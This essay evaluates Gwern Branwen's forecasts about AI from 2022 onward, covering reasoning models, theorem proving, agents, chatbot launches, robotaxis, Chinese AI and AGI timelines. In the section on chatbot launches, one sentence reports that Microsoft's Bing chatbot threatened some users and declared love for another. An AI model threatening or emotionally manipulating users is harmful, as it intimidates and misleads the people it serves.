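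He also expected more from "inner monologue", having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. He suggested that a model could invent hard questions, answer each one many times and then train on the most common answers. A month later, results from Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematics, showed how much room there was for improvement. According to *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, the medium-sized Minerva solved at least 68 percent of problems in one or more of 256 attempts. That was 25 points higher than its score when the most common answer was used, and 40 points higher than its score with a single attempt. The model could often produce a correct solution without being able to identify it. Developers later closed much of this gap by rewarding models for reasoning that led to correct answers, the method behind OpenAI's o1 in September 2024.

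The forecasts about sound were safer. Branwen thought voice synthesis was already "pretty much solved" and transcription mostly solved. OpenAI released Whisper, a strong multilingual transcription model, that September. Music took a little longer, but by April 2024 Suno and Udio could both turn written requests into complete songs with vocals.

### Right but late

Branwen ended the post by warning that most of what people expect does not happen within two years, "and not for any good reasons", but that most of it does within ten or twenty. Several of his own forecasts missed the two-year deadline and came true soon afterwards.

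He wrote that "morally, video is solved", meaning that it needed only engineering and computing power, though he allowed that these could take a long time. An essay on Nintil was less sure, describing the technology as in its infancy even after Google and Meta had shown their first text-to-video systems. In February 2024 OpenAI demonstrated Sora, which could make realistic clips of up to a minute, but did not open it to the public until that December. Branwen wrongly thought that whoever succeeded probably wouldn't release the trained model. Tencent and Alibaba both published capable video models for anyone to download within a year of the deadline.

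Branwen expected at least one development that nobody had predicted, and wondered whether it might be automated theorem proving. He reasoned that several useful things were arriving together: models that could write code, written reasoning, tree search, and mathematical knowledge learned from ordinary text.

In January 2024 DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. In July, two months after the deadline, DeepMind's AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, although people first had to translate the problems into a formal language and some solutions took days. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with 35 points, working in plain English within the contestants' time limit. AFP reported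 in July 2026 that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had achieved perfect scores. That October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three over a sign error. Branwen had written that theorem proving "may be near" a "phase transition". That phrase now looks right, and so do most of the ingredients he identified, but he earns less credit than for a firm forecast because he wrote only "may be near".

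He had higher hopes for agents. In May 2022, *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a DeepMind network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted text, images, button presses and joint movements into tokens, and trained Gato to imitate recordings of specialist programs. On more than 450 of 604 tasks, Gato got over halfway from random play to the specialist's score. It had only 1.2 billion parameters, because a bigger network would have been too slow to control a robot in real time.

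Branwen expected DeepMind to scale up Gato. He thought "Gato2" should be able to handle robotics, coding, conversation, image generation, games, web forms and spreadsheets, and that agents might go "overnight" from an infuriating research problem to something people could adapt to their own tasks. He was unsure whether Gato2 would generalise remarkably well, since a network with so many tasks to master has to memorise a lot before general skills become useful. He also said there might still be nothing after two years.

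Very little research followed Gato. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) reused its architecture, but used it to predict the effects of actions for a separate planner. Branwen blames the end of this research on Google's change of priorities after ChatGPT. The approach has since revived, and *OmniActor* (2025) lists several models that both operate computer screens and control robots. Meanwhile, developers gave language models most of the office skills on Branwen's list by teaching them to use tools. He had thought that the owner of such an agent would keep it and sell its labour, asking "why sell commoditized tokens when you can sell employees?" Companies instead sell access to agents by subscription and by the token.

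### The frightened giants

Branwen made the same mistake about access on a larger scale. He wrote that the giants would be "too terrified of PR" to let people use their models directly. He expected them to use the models behind the scenes, to rank search results or answer simple questions, while startups built the striking applications.

This was accurate for six months. Google kept its chatbot LaMDA almost entirely in-house. Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, on 15 November 2022 and took it down after three days of criticism.

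OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free web chatbot, on 30 November. Its model was a close relative of InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3 that OpenAI already sold to developers. A million people signed up in five days. Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" in December and announced a rival, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement for Bard showed it making a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public the next month. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for another, and Microsoft shortened its conversations but kept it running. Both companies kept their chatbots public despite the bad publicity that Branwen thought they feared. In April Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, to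 build Gemini. By October 2026 the Gemini app had a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

Branwen says he doesn't feel bad about this one. He calls ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and argues that nobody can predict such moments. No one inside or outside OpenAI realised how popular a somewhat better InstructGPT with a convenient web page would be.

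This is a good excuse for not naming the date. But he had flatly predicted that the giants would stay too frightened, which ruled out a rush whatever its timing. He also weakens the excuse by adding that it might have taken GPT-4, or the personality of Anthropic's Claude 3, to set off the rush. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024, so all three of his possible triggers fell within his two years. If any of them could have started it, the rush was much easier to foresee than its date. He did expect startups to build the exciting products, but he missed that if one succeeded, everyone else would lose out by staying cautious. In 2020 he had similarly doubted that rival laboratories would follow OpenAI.

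### Self-driving cars

Branwen predicted "no major progress in self-driving cars" however well robotics did in general. He argued that cars could not run the big new models, that the last fractions of a percent of reliability would remain a problem, and that the existing companies had too much invested in old hardware and software to take risks. He thought a brash startup building from scratch might finally succeed.

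In May 2024 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was providing 50,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco and part of Los Angeles (Fortune, 2024). Paying passengers were routinely riding in cars with nobody at the wheel, though one can argue about whether three cities amount to major progress, especially as Waymo's rival Cruise had stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. But Waymo's ridership was growing fast, and passed 100,000 rides a week by August 2024, according to Mathews (2024) in *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* puts it at 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. Waymo was also one of the oldest companies in the business, having begun as a Google project in 2009.

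Growth has slowed since. Sacra, an investment research firm, still put weekly trips at just over 500,000 in November 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) had reported the co-chief executive's promise of more than a million by the end of the year. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that California rides in September 2026 were up 50 percent on a year earlier, but that Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles that quarter without a passenger, and remote staff had to help about four times per hundred rides. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Branwen could still argue that robotaxis are not yet a good business, but he did not predict that,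 and he has not corrected his original forecast. His only later comment on the item, from 2025, confirms an aside about Japanese carmakers' attachment to hydrogen.

### Chinese AI

Branwen called China "overrated probably" and the United States "still underrated". He found the output of China's best-known models underwhelming and thought Xi Jinping was wrecking the country's technology industry, though he worried that Chinese research was becoming secret as part of an arms race.

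This judgment looked sound in May 2024 because the best American models were clearly ahead. It began to look wrong in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 and was free to download. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, those anyone can download and run, are Chinese. They trail the leading American systems by months, and American companies build products on these Chinese models. The United States still leads, and that half of his judgment remains correct.

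China's developers caught up this far despite American restrictions on advanced chips, which began five months after Branwen's post. They also worked largely in the open, though he had worried about secrecy. He had expected the next two years to show how much of China's research on mixtures of experts was worthless, and later added "much of it". But DeepSeek did much to establish the design he now prefers, which uses many small experts.

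### Unsettled or too vague

Branwen expected the largest vision models to overcome adversarial examples without special defences. These are inputs, usually images, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misread them. He relied on a 2021 mathematical result by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke. A network needs roughly as many parameters as training examples to memorise them, but it needs many times more to fit them smoothly, so that tiny changes to an input don't cause big changes in the answer. The factor grows with the amount of detail in each example. On this view, the vision models of the time were vulnerable to adversarial examples because they were far too small.

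The theorem shows that size is necessary for smoothness, not that it is sufficient. No model had confirmed his forecast by the deadline. In 2025 he explained that researchers had dropped the question, partly because the field had shifted to small models.

Continual learning means taking in new knowledge throughout a system's life without losing the old. Branwen thought it would simply happen when large models kept training on a stream of new data. He maintains that research supports this but concedes that nobody has put it into practice. Others see it as a serious obstacle. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it "a huge bottleneck" in the title of a 2025 essay, which Branwen's *‘AI scaling’ directory* lists.

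A few of the predictions are too vague to grade. Branwen expected the "leading edge" of work on tables of data to start "seriously switching" from decision trees to deep learning. He has since judged this "largely true", but he never said what would count as a switch. He was also "watching with interest" attempts to replace attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate words across a text, with simpler networks, but he didn't predict an outcome. His forecast of at least one big surprise was almost certain to come true, and he now says the surprise was ChatGPT.

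## AGI timelines and how others judge the record

Branwen's May 2022 list ranged from theorem proving to hydrogen cars, but he gave no date of his own for AGI. He came closest in August 2024, when Patel asked how his timeline had changed over the previous 20 years.

### From past 2050 to 2028

Branwen recalled in an interview that between about 2005 and 2010 he had put AGI "somewhere well past like 2050". He thought he might live to see it but was not sure he had a reasonable chance. After AlexNet in 2012, his estimate dropped by about two years per year until the interview. By then he considered 2028, which he called "the Anthropic timeline", a good starting point for personal planning.

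"Two years per year" probably means that the arrival date itself moved two years closer each year. Over the 12 years from 2012, it would have moved 24 years, from 2052 to 2028. That roughly fits "well past" 2050, although 2052 is only slightly past it. The phrase could also mean that the remaining wait shrank by two years each year. The passing of time would account for one of those two years, so the date would have moved only 12 years, from 2040 to 2028, which contradicts "well past" 2050.

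| When | What he said | Date on a straight line ending at 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | "Well past" 2050, as recalled in 2024 | – |
| 2012 | The date starts moving closer, as recalled in 2024 | 2052 |
| May 2022 | Mentions other people's forecasts of 2029 | 2032 |
| August 2024 | 2028 is a good starting point for planning | 2028 |

In a 2022 aside about Taiwan in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen warned that a Chinese invasion could wreck the island's chip factories and set chip progress back by several years, in which case readers could forget "all those 2029 AGI forecasts". He evidently took such forecasts seriously and thought they depended on the chip supply, but he did not say he shared them.

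The straight line can only be a rough summary of his views. The doubts he remembered having after AlphaGo don't fit a drop every year. The trend also couldn't have lasted long. If a forecast date is four years away and moves two years earlier each year, it meets the present after 16 months, so at that rate he would have expected AGI around the end of 2025.

### A date for planning

A median forecast is the date by which someone thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A planning date also depends on how much someone would lose by being wrong, and Branwen thought he would lose little. If AGI is a few years away, he can write down what he wants from a project and why it would be good, and leave the work to the AGI. If AGI has not arrived by then, he can still do the projects himself, and he would not have finished many of them in three years anyway.

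An example with invented numbers shows how far apart a planning date and a forecast date can be. Suppose postponing a 100-hour project saves all 100 hours if AGI arrives by 2028, but does harm equal to 10 hours of work if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that AGI arrives by then, waiting is the better choice when 100*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 9 percent. Someone who thought AGI by 2028 quite unlikely could therefore still sensibly plan for it.

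Branwen seems to have acted on the date. He said he was trying to limit himself to things he enjoyed regardless of AI, to the human part of a project, such as a proposal, and to recording preferences and judgments that no AI could work out on its own. "The AI cannot eat ice cream for you", he said. He thought many of other people's projects would be useful for two or three more years at best.

This forecast was less firm than it can seem. When Patel asked whether an AI would write an essay of Branwen's quality within two or three years, Branwen hesitated. He said this might not require AGI at all, since his existing writing already contained most of the material for many possible essays. He then turned to AGI in general and offered 2028. In *Gwern*, his published version of the interview, Patel headed this part "What to do in remaining 3 years until AGI", which implies 2027.

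Anthropic's own date is now earlier than the one Branwen borrowed. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel laureates in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, reports this forecast and is sceptical of it.

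Expert opinion on AGI timelines has swung widely since Branwen's interview. OpenAI's first reasoning models came out shortly afterwards, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes the wave of short timelines that followed. Scepticism returned in 2025, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Branwen deserves some credit for treating 2028 as a serious possibility before the reasoning models appeared.

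By November 2026 the date no longer looked extreme. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development. The update put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

The same month, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The paper estimates the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued until the end of 2028, it would reach about 3,300 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. But METR's tasks mostly involve software,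 and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so even reaching 3,300 hours would not establish that AI could do the full range of human intellectual work.

As of December 2026, Branwen's 2028 date for AGI has not yet arrived. If it passes without AGI, that will count only mildly against him, because he never said how likely he thought that date was.

In the interview, he predicted that companies would automate ordinary workers first and then move upwards, because replacing people at the bottom is easier to accept. Eventually a human chief executive would choose among proposals from a pyramid of AI workers. He argued that if humans kept an advantage in long-term vision, such a firm would outcompete one run entirely by AI, which would keep making defensible but short-sighted choices. This forecast is also unresolved.

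### Shane Legg's dates

In the interview, Branwen recited Shane Legg's predictions of generalist AI systems around 2019, human-like agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030. He had followed Legg's blog while doubting the whole approach. Some readers credit these predictions to Branwen, which would make his record much more impressive. His own copy of the interview opens quotation marks where Legg's predictions begin, but Patel's transcript has none there, so a hurried reader could mistake the dates for Branwen's.

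Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, attributed this forecast to Branwen in its profile of him. The site's *Source Check* marks the claim as unsupported because the cited source does not mention any such forecast.

Legg's first date comes from a post at the end of 2011, quoted in *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis*. He expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", meaning a system that had learned basic vision, sound processing, movement and language and could solve simple problems, including new ones. The essay suggests that GPT-2 arguably fulfilled the spirit of this forecast in 2019, but GPT-2 handled only text. Gato came much closer in 2022. It could process language and images and control a robot arm, though it did not process sound. Legg was therefore a few years early on the details. When Legg made the forecast, Branwen by his own account still put AGI past 2050.

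### Scaling, China and reasoning models

Branwen's later writing contains several forecasts, but no new AGI date stated as plainly as 2028. In August 2024 he shared an Epoch AI report on whether AI scaling could continue through 2030, adding "(yes)" to the title, according to the LessWrong page *Scaling laws*. He may only have been summarising Epoch AI's answer, but it matches his other statements about scaling at the time.

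That November, Branwen addressed the opposite view in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* (2024). He argued that people who say scaling has diminishing returns ought to mean that models are doing worse than the known scaling laws predict. By the formula he used in 2020, three successive tenfold increases in compute should lower GPT-3's loss from 1.73 to 1.55, 1.39 and then 1.24. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss slightly less, as the scaling laws predict. A model that used a thousand times GPT-3's compute and only reached 1.35 would be evidence of a slowdown. This is a fair test of the scaling laws, but it doesn't show whether a slightly lower loss is worth the money to a customer.

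The next day, in *The State of Chinese AI* (2024), Branwen set out what he called an "extreme bear case". He guessed that mainland China already had hundreds of thousands of H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, but they were scattered in small lots. Training a leading model takes a single owner with one well-integrated data centre and the will to run it for three months or more. He thought the will was scarcer, because founders whose startups failed might have to repay investors out of their own savings, and success could be politically dangerous. Chinese developers would therefore keep copying Western models cheaply and always be "just 6 months behind", even if the United States lifted its sanctions.

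Unusually for him, he gave readers three dates on which to check the argument.

| Date | His question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Is research in Mandarin or English, and where did the result everyone is imitating come from? | Partly held up: English, but DeepSeek's R1 was among the most imitated results |
| November 2025 | Is the world's best AI data centre in mainland China? | Held up: the leading ones were American |
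| May 2026 | Do people use a Chinese model for the hardest tasks because it is clearly better? | Held up: the best models were American |

The test he set was easy to pass, however, because China could be much stronger than he described and still not lead on any of these measures. He had written that there were no exciting new Chinese models, and R1 appeared two months later. He also said that he did not believe all of the argument too strongly, because China was far away and he knew no Mandarin.

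A commenter who had looked at one of Branwen's sources called him a "somewhat lossy reflection" of what the physicist Stephen Hsu had reported from China. The comment appeared on *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. It quoted Hsu's podcast, in which he described "quiet confidence" among Chinese scientists and investors that nothing outsiders did would stop the country's rise. This is very different from the demoralised industry in Branwen's bear case, although confidence among investors does not prove that they are spending enough.

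Branwen's doubts about Chinese ambition led him to question American policy. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024), he granted that the United States would very plausibly reach AGI first, since it was the only side racing. He then asked what it would do with a lead of a year or two. Its success would show that AGI was possible and push China and others to start racing. The United States could then try to sabotage their programmes, bomb them, buy them off with a licence, or enjoy the economic growth until they caught up. Branwen doubted that any government would carry out the drastic options, and without them the lead would soon disappear.

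He compared this with the atomic bomb, which the United States kept building after it became clear that Germany and Japan had no serious rival project. The essay is more a call for a plan than a prediction, but it assumes that a lead would last only a year or two. If the first AGI sped up research enough to widen the gap, followers might never catch up, and the leader would have more choices than he allows.

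His most influential comment of this period concerned o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In January 2025 he argued that much of o1's value lay in producing training data for the next model. When o1 eventually solved a hard problem, developers could remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train its successor on the rest, so that the new model would reach such answers more directly. Letting a model think for longer raises its score immediately, but the gains soon level off, and the developer then needs a smarter model. He inferred that a laboratory might do better to reserve its strongest model for internal use and sell small, cheap models trained on its output. He was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, an expensive version of o1.

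As of December 2026, this has partly held up. OpenAI used an unreleased model for its October mathematics manuscripts, but it and its rivals have also kept selling powerful new models. He was less sure about o1-style training itself, warning that it might turn out to be "one weird trick" that raised benchmark scores once, after which progress would return to normal. METR's measurements do not look like a single jump.

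The titles in *Blog Posts*, an index of his short pieces, suggest that he then wrote less about forecasting. Of six pieces listed for 2026 up to June, only *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) bears on it. It refers to Moravec's "vindication" and includes questions about whether his forecast of human-level AI by about 2040 is early, late or on time and, if it is on course to be late, what language models lack that would take another 14 years to fix. The list is poor evidence of Branwen's own timeline, because he generated it quickly with a prompt and its metadata lists two AI models as co-authors, though the wording sounds as if it came from someone who expects AGI well before 2040.

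### What others make of him

Patel introduced Branwen as one of the first people to see the scaling of language models coming, and as a deep influence on the people building AGI. The first claim is based on *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Patel called him one of the only people outside OpenAI in 2020 with a detailed, evidence-based theory of how AI was progressing. The qualification "outside OpenAI" matters because the company had already bet a lot of money on scaling.

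Patel offered no examples in his introduction for the second claim, about influence. He was also a friendly judge. The two men liked each other, and Patel persuaded Gwern to set up a donation page after the episode.

Longterm Wiki's profile, by contrast, described his impact as largely confined to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and takes a strong interest in AI risk. The site's own check lists this as a misleading paraphrase. The cited source does describe his influence as largely limited to that community, but it does not contrast this with mainstream research. Willison (2025), a post on the programmer Simon Willison's widely read software blog, is a small counterexample because it quoted the o1 comment. His influence does not show whether his forecasts were right.

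People who examined particular arguments, as Finnveden and nost did with the 2020 essay, offer more useful criticism. People who praise a forecaster in general terms tend to mention the successes. The title of Patel's episode describes a writer "who predicted AI trajectory", which is fair to the essay's argument about scaling but leaves out the essay's prediction that GPT-3 would not start an arms race.

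### Why nobody can score his calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance come true. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

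Branwen's main AI forecasts can't be scored with such a formula because he stated them in words rather than probabilities. In 2022 he wrote that theorem proving "may be near" a breakthrough. If he meant 80 percent, the later success gives him an excellent score of 0.04. If he meant 30 percent, he gets 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got for 50 percent. A critic and an admirer could therefore reach different verdicts by each choosing the number that suited them.

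He has also made forecasts in other fields. His *'forecasting' directory* lists essays on which Google products would close, a series of anime films and the plot of a Harry Potter fan fiction. PredictionBook and Metaculus, websites where people record probabilities and later see how accurate they were, could score people only on the questions they chose to answer there. Skill at predicting which Google products will close would be weak evidence of skill at predicting AGI.

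A judge can still grade a text that gives no probabilities by checking each prediction separately. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. Its year-by-year story is easier to check than an essay. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* breaks it into separate predictions. The evaluator had the impression that Kokotajlo did better on specific technical claims than on effects on society, and that he underestimated AI's capabilities. Branwen's 2022 forecasts have a similar weakness, since his worst mistake was about how companies would behave.

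The evaluator also tested whether an AI model could do the grading. OpenAI's o3-mini read the story in short pieces, listed the predictions in each, and then checked for any it had missed. It graded only the predictions for 2022 and 2023, because its training data ended in October 2023. The evaluator tried several ways of extracting predictions and kept the one whose count came closest to the count made by hand. But two lists of equal length can contain different predictions, and splitting one correct claim into three makes the forecaster look better.

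*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) applies a stricter procedure to a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, the grader found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. Branwen underrated such models in much the same way in his bear case on China. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. Branwen did something similar with his three dates for China, but he has never said what would count as AGI arriving in 2028.
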